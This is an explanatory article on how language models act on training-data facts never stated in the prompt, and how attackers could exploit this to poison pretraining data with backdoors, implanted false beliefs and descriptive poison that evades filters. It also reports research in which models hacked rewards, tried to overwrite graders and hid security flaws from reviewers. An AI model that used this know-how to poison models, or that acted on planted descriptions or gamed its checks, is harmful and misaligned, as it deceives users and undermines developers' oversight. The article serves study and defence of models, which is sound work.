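# Out-of-context reasoning as a means of poisoning language models

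## What out-of-context reasoning and data poisoning are

Out-of-context reasoning is when a language model answers a question or takes an action using information from its training that is not in the prompt, without writing out any reasoning. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training text so that the trained model behaves as they want. If a model can act on facts that appear only in its training data, an attacker might change its behaviour by publishing facts, and a person checking the pages one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

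### Training stages and who can reach them

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large corpus, mostly text from the public web. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but is awkward to use.

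In post-training, the developer turns that base model into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and operates other software. The developer gives the model good responses to imitate, then typically applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the rest. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any later training on a smaller dataset. A hospital that trains a finished model further on radiology images is fine-tuning it, and so is a researcher who trains one on a few thousand invented sentences to see what it picks up. Much of the evidence on out-of-context reasoning comes from experiments like the researcher's, which are far cheaper than pretraining.

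An attacker's access to training data depends on the stage of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check post-training data by hand, but a pretraining corpus is too big to verify in full. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or post large amounts of text on a website. They cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing edits to appear in the periodic snapshots that developers use for training. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

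### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Some poisoning affects every user. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand of product to another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, whoever was asking. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The output or action that the trigger sets off is called the payload.

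A trigger can be a string that nobody would type by accident, or something more ordinary. Language models can parse complex meaning, so an attacker can also use a concept instead of a fixed word, as *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The payload might be gibberish, an answer the model would normally refuse to give or, in an agent, a command that runs on the user's computer. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger.

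### Reasoning in and out of context

A model's context is the text it processes when it responds, such as the user's question, the developer's instructions and any accompanying documents. In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Evans (2023) used a simple logical inference to contrast reasoning in context with reasoning out of context. If the prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", a capable model can easily tell whether B is true. If the two premises are instead separate training documents, and the prompt asks only whether B is true, the model has to supply both premises from what it learned in training and answer without writing out its reasoning.

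In the usual example, from *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented a company called Latent AI and a chatbot called Pangolin, and asked models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to an English question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, and a model might arrive at it in several ways.

A model may reply in German because the prompt contains an instruction to do so, which it follows in context. It may also reply in German because its training data contained the same prompt with a German reply, which it memorised. Berglund and colleagues were interested in a case with neither the instruction nor the memorised example. The model can learn from one document that Latent AI makes Pangolin, and from another that Pangolin answers in German. No document shows Pangolin replying to anybody, and the document about German shares no keyword with the prompt.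 If the model replies in German in this case, it has reasoned out of context.

A model's reply can look the same however the model reached it, so an experimenter has to control the training data to tell how it did. Berglund and colleagues say that a model *M* reasons out of context when a training document *d* influences its output *M(x)* on a prompt *x*, and the connection between *d* and *x* is not obvious. Influence requires that the model would have answered differently had it never trained on *d* or on another document with the same information. An experimenter can check this by training a second model without *d*. Berglund and colleagues offer no rigorous test of "not obvious", and they concede that nearly all of a language model's reasoning draws to some degree on information outside the prompt.

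Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Berglund and colleagues excluded written reasoning because people can read those steps and catch a model that is about to do something dangerous. An attack can still work if the poisoned model writes out the two facts before acting on them, but anyone monitoring the reasoning has a chance to stop it. Without the written steps, they have only the final answer to go on.

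### Three abilities an attacker might use

The Pangolin example bundles together skills that are worth separating, because they would hide poison to different degrees.

The simplest form of out-of-context reasoning is acting on a stated rule. If the prompt mentions the chatbot Pangolin by name, the model needs only one stored fact, that Pangolin answers in German, so the task is one-hop. The model must still act on that fact, which Berglund and colleagues describe as going from declarative information to procedural knowledge. Storing the fact that a chatbot answers in German is different from composing a German sentence about the weather at the right moment. An attacker relying on this ability would publish declarative poison, which is text that states a fact or rule without showing an example of the behaviour. A careful reader could still find the rule, because all of it is in one document.

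Joining two stated facts is harder. If the prompt mentions only Latent AI, the model must connect the company to its chatbot, Pangolin, and Pangolin to German, which is a two-hop task. The models of 2023 sometimes succeeded at the one-hop version but rarely at the two-hop version. An attacker could put the two facts on unrelated websites. Evans suggested testing whether a model has made such a connection by training one model on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", training another without "A implies C", and comparing how they handle that statement. If they behave alike, the second model has inferred it. Splitting the facts appeals to a poisoner because a filter would look for "A implies C", which appears nowhere in the corpus.

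A model may also infer something that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, named this inductive out-of-context reasoning. They fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a place they called City 50337. One document might give its distance from Sydney and another its distance from somewhere else, and together the distances identify it as Paris. When the researchers asked what country City 50337 is in, with no distances in the prompt, the model could answer France. The reasoning is "inductive" because the model pools many observations, and "out-of-context" because it saw them only in training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) uses "inductive out-of-context reasoning" for inferring common patterns from observations in the training data, including when a model can describe a behaviour it has learned from examples.

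Treutlein and colleagues were concerned with censoring training data. A developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave hints from which a model can reconstruct it. A poisoner would plant such hints deliberately, pointing to a fact or trait that the developer would have deleted if it were stated openly. Hiding it this way probably makes the poisoning less likely to work, though. The less the documents state, the more the model has to infer, and Treutlein and colleagues called its performance at this unreliable.

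### The open question of 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. Section 3.6.4 concerns poisoning by out-of-context reasoning, specifically whether an adversary could create "arbitrary test-time vulnerabilities" by adding only descriptions of the intended behaviour to the pretraining data. These vulnerabilities are weaknesses that the attacker chooses and that appear when people use the model.

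Both of their examples use Pangolin. An attacker might write documents describing it as unable to do arithmetic, hoping that the model would then fail at sums on purpose. Or the documents might say that it helps with fraud when users give a certain password. The password would then trigger a backdoor, even though the corpus contained no worked example of fraud.

This wording is hard to satisfy, and "arbitrary" is the most demanding part. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining had already exposed their models to answering in German, and no developer trains a model to refuse to do it. Success with German therefore would not show that a description could make a model help with fraud after post-training had taught it to refuse. The poison must also consist only of descriptions, without even a few demonstrations mixed in. Because it enters at pretraining, its effects must survive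 all of the developer's later training.

In these examples, Berglund and colleagues prompted the model to answer as a character called Pangolin. A deployed assistant has a different name, so a description of Pangolin may not affect it. The attacker would have to write about the real assistant, or about any assistant in a given situation. To apply the description to itself, the model would need what Berglund and colleagues call self-locating knowledge. Their example is an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a severe illness, but does nothing because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt.

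Anwar and colleagues cited evidence that larger models are better at out-of-context reasoning, which would mean the risk grows as models improve. Evans had been less sure, because he saw little gain from size once he accounted for larger models being better at the same tasks in context.

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues knew of no demonstration that an attacker could poison a language model's pretraining data by any method, which they attributed largely to expense. They estimated that pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), would cost about $300,000. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated such an attack that October, using poison that contained examples of the bad behaviour. Two years later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in small agents using pretraining data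 that described the behaviour instead.

### What a reader of the poison would see

Ordinary poisoning uses demonstration poison, training text that shows the bad behaviour itself, so a defender can look for the poison by looking for the behaviour. Souly and colleagues wanted models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, so each of their documents contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. As few as 250 such documents were enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but anyone who opened one would have noticed something odd. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats between a user and an assistant. To teach a model to comply with harmful requests, they wrote chats in which the user made such a request, with the trigger attached, and the assistant gave an unsafe response.

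Descriptions of a behavior give a filter little to detect. A sentence about how some assistant treats certain requests could appear in a manual, a changelog or a forum post, and the web already contains many true sentences like it. A filter strict enough to remove all such sentences would also remove much of what a model should learn about software.

Hu and colleagues give further reasons for an attacker to prefer descriptions to demonstrations. Someone poisoning a pretraining corpus does not know which chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, the developer will later use, so they have to guess it when writing demonstrations. Descriptions in ordinary prose need no template, so a defender cannot filter them out by searching for one. Hu and colleagues also expected a stated rule to carry over better to new situations, since clean post-training can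 teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about one particular case.

A reviewer who knew what to look for could still spot such documents, because in Hu and colleagues' design the poisoned text links the trigger to the payload within a single document. For each document to look harmless on its own, the model must combine facts or infer them, which requires more of it than the 2024 question did.

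### Poisoned retrieval

Many products pair a model with a search system that fetches documents relevant to a user's question and places them in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can write to those documents can mislead the model. According to *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, this kind of poisoning requires only access to the corpus that the system searches, whereas classical data poisoning targets the training pipeline. In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, five poisoned documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%.

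NIST makes the same division by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control of training data. Indirect prompt injection requires control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that a model takes in at run time, so that their text can carry instructions into the prompt.

When a model repeats or follows poison in a retrieved document, it is reasoning in context, because the document is in the prompt. The operator can log the prompt, find the document and delete it, and later answers will no longer draw on it. If the model was instead trained on the poison, the effect is in its parameters, and deleting the document from the corpus doesn't change the model. NIST describes exact removal as retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved version.

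The vocabulary overlaps confusingly. *TRIS* uses "trigger" for the part of a poisoned document that gets the search system to fetch it, and "payload" for the part that steers the answer. Neither involves a backdoor in the model. But an attacker can combine the methods. In one set-up that Hu and colleagues consider, the model learns the rule in pretraining and later encounters the trigger on a web page that the agent reads. Someone inspecting that page for malicious instructions would find only a meaningless string, because the command comes from the model.

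## Acting on a rule the model has only read about

Both attacks that Anwar and colleagues imagined in 2024 depend on a model behaving in a certain way because it has read a description of that behaviour. Berglund and colleagues had tested whether models do this a year earlier. Their first attempt failed, and the models acted on the descriptions only after the researchers changed how they wrote the descriptions.

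### Seven invented chatbots

Pangolin was one of seven fictitious chatbots, each with its own task and a one-sentence description. Aardvark, for instance, answered the name of a country with its international calling code, and Quokka replied to everything with the same sentence. No training document showed any of the seven doing its task. After fine-tuning a model on the descriptions, the researchers gave it each chatbot's name with 100 test questions and counted the replies that fitted that chatbot's task. The test was one-hop because the prompt included the chatbot's name.

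Experiment 1a used the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters and had received no post-training. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 copies of each description, for up to five passes through the data. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and it scored higher after one pass than after five. The researchers attributed the increase from 2% to noise in the automated grading of one task.

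In Experiment 1b the researchers replaced the copies with paraphrases. They had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description in a range of styles, and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%.

They also tried to teach the model that descriptions are worth following. They added three more chatbots and supplied 50 worked examples for each of these, alongside the descriptions, so that the model could learn how a description relates to a chatbot's replies. With copied descriptions, these examples made no measurable difference. With paraphrases, they brought the largest GPT-3 to an average of 37% on the original seven tasks. The average conceals very uneven results:

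| Chatbot | Described task | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Reply with one fixed sentence | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Label the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Extract a name from a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

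The best-known example in this literature, the chatbot that answers in German, failed completely here, partly because of how the test prompt was worded. With different wording, GPT-3 answered in German on most questions, even in the harder two-document experiment. Across seven prompt formats, the largest model's average ranged from 5% to 42%, and the 42% came from a format that encouraged it to write out its reasoning first.

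Quokka would encourage an attacker most. Producing a memorised sentence whenever a certain name comes up is close to what a backdoor with a fixed payload requires, and even the smallest model often did it. Anwar and colleagues' example of a chatbot that deliberately fails at arithmetic looks more like Albatross, and no model that Berglund and colleagues tested scored above 1% on Albatross.

### Why varied wording beats repetition

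The models that failed to act on the chatbots' descriptions had still learned them. Berglund and colleagues tested the models' recall of the descriptions with 50 prompts that had not appeared in training. Given enough data, even the smallest models reached the best possible score, but they improved much less at putting the descriptions into practice.

Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrasing helps. It probably helps because a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising one string of words, without having to store the fact in a way that a differently worded prompt can retrieve. Word order seems to matter too. The researchers noticed that a model fine-tuned on a sentence like "this man was the mayor of that town" did not become more likely to name the man when the prompt began with the town. Some paraphrases put the chatbot first and others put its behaviour first, so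 the model is trained on both orders.

Someone who posted the same sentence on a thousand websites would therefore waste most of the effort, and exact duplicates are also the easiest text for a developer to delete. A language model can easily reword the sentence, and the paraphrases look more natural because true facts appear on the web in many phrasings. An attacker need not reword every document, because in the runs that included worked examples, replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases was enough to raise accuracy clearly above the baseline.

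Accuracy rose with size across the four GPT-3 models, from 10% to 14%, 29% and 37%, though Evans's reservation about the effect of size applies to these figures. When Berglund and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, performance fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the total, but a pretraining corpus would dilute the descriptions far more.

### When later training rewards the described behaviour

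Experiment 3 looked at whether descriptions could change what a model learns afterwards. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on paraphrased descriptions that included Pangolin's. They fine-tuned a control on the same data with the Pangolin descriptions removed, a difference of less than 10%. Then they trained both models by reinforcement learning, using prompts that asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a film review. The reward for a reply *y* was:

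*R(y)* = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × is_german(*y*)

The first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is. The second adds 10 if the review is in German. Any review in German therefore scores at least 10, while one in English scores at most 1. The prompts were in English and never mentioned German.

The control never found the larger reward. Its reviews became more and more positive, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs per model.

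Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces sometimes. A model with no reason to answer an English request in German will almost never do so, which leaves the training little to reward. The descriptions presumably made German just likely enough for the training to reinforce it. In Experiment 1b, LLaMA-7B had answered only 9% of Pangolin's questions in German.

This gives an attacker another way to use a weak effect. The poison could describe a shortcut that happens to earn reward in the developer's own training, which would then reinforce it, so the poison would not have to make the model misbehave reliably by itself. However, the attacker would have to guess a real flaw in the reward function, which developers rarely publish. Berglund and colleagues call the German bonus a "backdoor" in the reward function, which differs from a backdoor in a model, but the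 trained model did end up with something similar. It answered in German mainly when the prompt named Pangolin, and about a tenth as often or less when the prompt named either of two other chatbots.

### From paraphrases to synthetic documents

Researchers have since developed synthetic document fine-tuning, a more thorough way of teaching a model through text alone. It trains the model on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied it as a safety tool in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. In one application, they taught a model false instructions for dangerous tasks, so that a user who got past its refusals would learn nothing useful. When they got past the refusals themselves, the model almost always gave the false instructions.

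Their procedure begins with a long description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then:

1. extracts the key facts from that description;
2. lists the kinds of document that might mention each fact, such as news reports or textbooks;
3. sketches ideas for individual documents of each kind;
4. writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.

Wang and colleagues typically generated 40,000 documents for each claim and fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on them as if they were more pretraining data. They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Their tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to a much harder task, in which the model saw both the true and the false account and had to reason about which was more likely.

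Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model that had already been post-trained. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks where the temperature mattered but nobody asked about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because heat affects how long ovens last. The fine-tuned models often used the false information in their work, except with the most absurd claims.

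This is a considerable advance on Experiment 1b. The models trained on articles and reports, then applied the claim in practical tasks without any examples. However, the tests allowed written reasoning, so they do not isolate out-of-context reasoning as strictly as Berglund and colleagues tried to.

Slocum and colleagues held the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same background description. Paraphrases were enough for direct questions about the claim, where more variety made little difference, but variety again helped substantially on the indirect tasks. An attacker who expects users to mention the trigger by name might therefore manage with paraphrases, but one who wants the model to act in situations only loosely connected with the claim would need many kinds of document.

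Slocum and colleagues found that a document's realism mattered much less than whether it stated the claim clearly and kept its story consistent. This is inconvenient for an attacker, who would rather keep the claim vague enough to escape notice.

An attacker could generate the text cheaply. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that it would take $16 with a cheaper model. Models typically adopted a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller varied set worked nearly as well. Several thousand documents is still far more than the 250 demonstrations that Souly and colleagues needed, though the two experiments differ in almost every respect. An attacker would also have to get the documents into a corpus where they would make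 up a tiny share of the text, whereas they made up half of it in Slocum and colleagues' experiment.

### The claims that fail to take hold

How well a claim takes hold depends heavily on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sorted theirs into four groups:

- **Events after the model's training data ends**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The model has read nothing that contradicts them.
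- **False but conceivable events from before that date**, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour.
- **Subtle technical falsehoods**, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square.

Only the egregious claims failed. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict success before fine-tuning from the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

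Attempts to teach a model a false rule often failed only in part. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing a false cubic law of gravity, and the model used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it the true and false accounts together, it recognised that the cubic law was wrong.

A model can act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took a model trained on synthetic documents, which claimed that human reviewers always skip code marked with a certain kind of comment, and instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments to its flawed code, although it nearly always identified the claim as false when it could compare the true and false versions. Putting the claim in the prompt also worked, so the documents weren't necessary for this task.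 But the result suggests that an attack can succeed if the model uses a claim at the right moment, even if it would reject the claim when asked to evaluate it.

The most promising subjects for an attacker are new ones, such as a recently released tool, an unfamiliar file format or a forthcoming assistant, because the model has little or no earlier information about them. A claim that an assistant helps with fraud would still have to overcome the assistant's post-training. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated factual claims and say that implanting values or larger systems of connected beliefs has not yet been tested.

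### How well implanted claims survive a challenge

Poisoning would be of limited use if the model dropped the false belief as soon as someone questioned it. Slocum and colleagues told their fine-tuned models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The models' belief in the false claims fell only slightly. The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each claim over four turns. The models held on to most of the claims and often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. When the same claims came from a persuasive prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model used them in its work but often gave them up when challenged.

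Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, saw a similar difference in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, and compared them with one model trained to accept whatever claim its prompt contained. In one test, a simulated user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The copies fine-tuned on a claim maintained it more often than the model that was given the claim in its prompt.

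More reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and pushed it to think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it stated that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. A monitor reading a chain of thought like this would have to recognize that the premise was false in order to object, because the argument itself appears honest.

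The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter kind, trained on implanted claims as well as ordinary ones, picked out most of the falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events from after the end of the training data and three of the five about events from before it. These claims are also the easiest to implant.

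Researchers dispute whether any of this amounts to belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model fine-tuned in this way may be role-playing, or may hold the claim only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than the single belief we expect, and that the measurements are therefore the weakest part of this research. Slocum and colleagues partly address the role-play concern. A model prompted to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but gave the claim up when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models mostly kept it. The dispute matters less for poisoning than for safety research, because an attack works if the tendency to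 act appears in the situation the attacker has in mind.

### Side effects that might give the poison away

Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one subject tends to make a model bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that an ALS drug had won unanimous approval, and it mentioned the drug when a user asked for general advice about careers in healthcare policy. They reduced the problem by mixing in web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a marker. They excluded the marker from the training objective so that the model associated the subject with it. An attacker who only publishes text doesn't need to mix in web pages, because any large corpus already contains plenty of other material, but can't exclude a marker from the training objective.

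Sutradhar and Roger found a narrower side effect in models they had fine-tuned on a single claim. These models became worse at telling whether things were real or fictional, including places from well-known stories and a river the researchers had made up. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within noise of the original model's, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

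Implanted claims can also change a model's other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept unrelated beliefs more stable, but did not always adjust related ones to fit the new claim. An attacker would want related beliefs to change and unrelated ones to stay the same, and neither model did this reliably.

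### Documents about the assistant itself

The attacks that Anwar and colleagues had in mind involve descriptions of how an AI system behaves, rather than a cake temperature. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Anthropic's assistant Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another describing it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms, without examples, and used related keywords about equally often. The researchers then continued training several pretrained Anthropic models on one set or the other.

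The models tended to behave more like the description they had read. In the largest of a series of internal models, the first set of documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. A separate Haiku model went from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and to 2.9% with the second. Since the two sets had similar keywords, the difference must come largely from what the documents claimed about Claude. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

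More serious misbehaviour remained very rare. In one test, a model could cheat on a programming exercise by overwriting the code that graded its work. After simplified post-training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the Haiku model that had read the first set tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set.

More realistic post-training then reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. It also removed nearly all the increase in deceptive behaviour, although small increases in milder reward hacking remained. The researchers applied supervised training and reinforcement learning separately, and they expect a production system that uses both in turn to reduce the effects further.

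The effects were modest for the amount of text used. The first set of documents came to about 150 million tokens, many times what Slocum and colleagues used for a claim. Hu, Wright and colleagues call the work preliminary and name the volume of text as a key limitation. The models could also write in a scratchpad before answering. When they had to answer political questions directly, some effect on flattery of the user's views remained after reinforcement learning, but none remained after supervised training.

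One follow-up experiment resembles what happened with Pangolin. Hu, Wright and colleagues took models that had been trained on the documents and showed very little reward-seeking after supervised training, then put them through reinforcement learning in a toy environment that encouraged reward hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the rest. The supervised training had suppressed the effect of the documents without removing it.

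## Joining two facts from separate documents

An attacker who splits a rule between two documents needs a model that can combine the halves. Berglund and colleagues tested this two-hop ability in Experiment 1c, and their models mostly failed.

The two-hop experiment gave each of the seven chatbots two aliases, such as "Latent's AI assistant", and added documents linking each alias to the chatbot's name. No document that contained an alias mentioned the chatbot's task. The experiment kept everything that had helped in the one-hop version, including the paraphrases and the worked examples for three other chatbots, but the test prompts referred to the chatbots only by alias. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%, compared with 17% for the largest GPT-3 on the one-hop test after training on paraphrased descriptions alone.

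One cannot tell from the 9% where the models went wrong. A model might have failed to connect the alias to the name, or it might have connected them and then failed at the task, as GPT-3 often did even when the prompt named the chatbot. A clearer test needs questions with short factual answers, so that joining the facts is the only hard part.

### When both facts are new

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built a test from invented facts about marriages and birthplaces. Each pair of facts forms a chain, *e1* → *e2* → *e3*. In one chain, Russ (*e1*) is married to Hay (*e2*), who was born in a city called Showing (*e3*). The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born without naming *e2*, which researchers call the bridge entity. Because the facts are fictional, no model could have read the answer during pretraining.

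The researchers generated 693 chains. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the reasoning written out and once directly. These chains were meant to teach the models to join facts in general. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question, the training set came to 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

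They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four models learned the single facts, and they did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, none did better than chance.

A model may learn to assign the right answer a slightly higher probability without ever choosing it, and accuracy would not show this. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the probability assigned to the correct city. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability assigned to a city taken at random from another question's answer. In Berglund and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, later training amplified a weak tendency to answer in German, but an attacker seems to have no such tendency to amplify here.

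Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the problem inside the network in two ways. A transformer, the type of network these models use, processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. To look up two facts in one pass, it must find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. If facts were scattered at random, about half the chains would be in the right order, so bad ordering alone would leave accuracy near 50%. The researchers still forced the correct order by training the marriages into the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its computation. The model learned to do this for the practice chains but not for new ones.

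Their best guess is that the model stores Hay in two different forms. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce the name as an output. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to use the name as an input. To answer directly, the model must use the output of one lookup as the input to the next, but nothing in training has made the two forms compatible. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that models often identified the bridge entity correctly but did not use it in later layers.

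### One new fact attached to a familiar one

The result changes if the model has already learned one of the two facts. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small sets of facts, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. For example, one person's favourite programming language was Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, then asked it questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but nothing in its training data connected him with the fictional person.

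The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. When it answered two-hop questions directly, it scored about 20% on average, with large differences between types of question. It was unlikely to answer correctly when it could not recall the old fact, so this score is perhaps a third of what was achievable. The researchers ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as explanations, but could not explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference.

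Suppose somebody wants a model to tell visitors to an invented music festival, the Merrow Festival, which currency to use. They could publish pages that place the festival in Iceland and rely on the model already knowing that Iceland uses the króna. Or they could invent both facts, with one website placing the festival on an island called Tolvane and another saying that Tolvane's currency is the dorrin. If Balesni and colleagues' averages held here, a model answering directly would name the króna about one time in five, but would name the dorrin no more often than by guessing.

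However, the easier plan limits what the attacker can achieve. Planting one fact can lead the model only to conclusions it already associates with Iceland. A document could say that Pangolin answers in the official language of Austria, which would keep the word "German" out of the poison. But the model cannot supply a command or web address it has never seen, so the attacker would have to plant that too, and the chain would again depend on two new facts.

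Balesni and colleagues always put the new fact at the start of the chain. An attacker might prefer to put it second. Users would ask about a well-known product, and the model would recall the company that makes it, then draw on a false claim about that company from a planted document. Users wouldn't have to type an unfamiliar name to trigger the attack. The 20% figure may not apply here, because the model would have to use a newly learned fact for its second lookup.

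### The order of words in the planted sentence

A model may store even a single fact in a form that it can use in only one direction. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but does not make A more likely after B, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, Berglund and colleagues' model could not name the mayor when the prompt began with the town. The failure occurs only when the model has read the fact in one order, since text in the other order would teach it the reverse directly.

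The attacker therefore has to state every fact in the chain in the order that leads from the user's question to the payload, and with two planted facts, could get the order wrong in either. If the question is about the Merrow Festival, a page saying that the festival takes place in Iceland helps, but a page that begins with Iceland and then lists the festival among its events may not, although a human reader would learn the same thing from both.

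An attacker can easily avoid stating a fact in only one order, since paraphrasing it will often produce both. A large pretraining run probably won't make up for a missing order. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence of the reversal curse in models that learned their facts from ordinary pretraining text.

### How a model can pass a two-hop test without two hops

Tests with real facts often make models look better at joining facts than they are. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the right answer by combining the facts that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles. But it could also answer "the United States" because that country appears so often in text about her, without using any fact about the Olympics.

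Balesni and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning. When they tested 19 models on real facts, they dropped every question that a model could still answer with the starting point or the first link left out. On the remaining questions, many of the models had zero accuracy in most categories when they answered directly. When they wrote out their reasoning, most of the models had some success in at least half of the categories. The filter cannot rule out that a model had read an answer in its training data.

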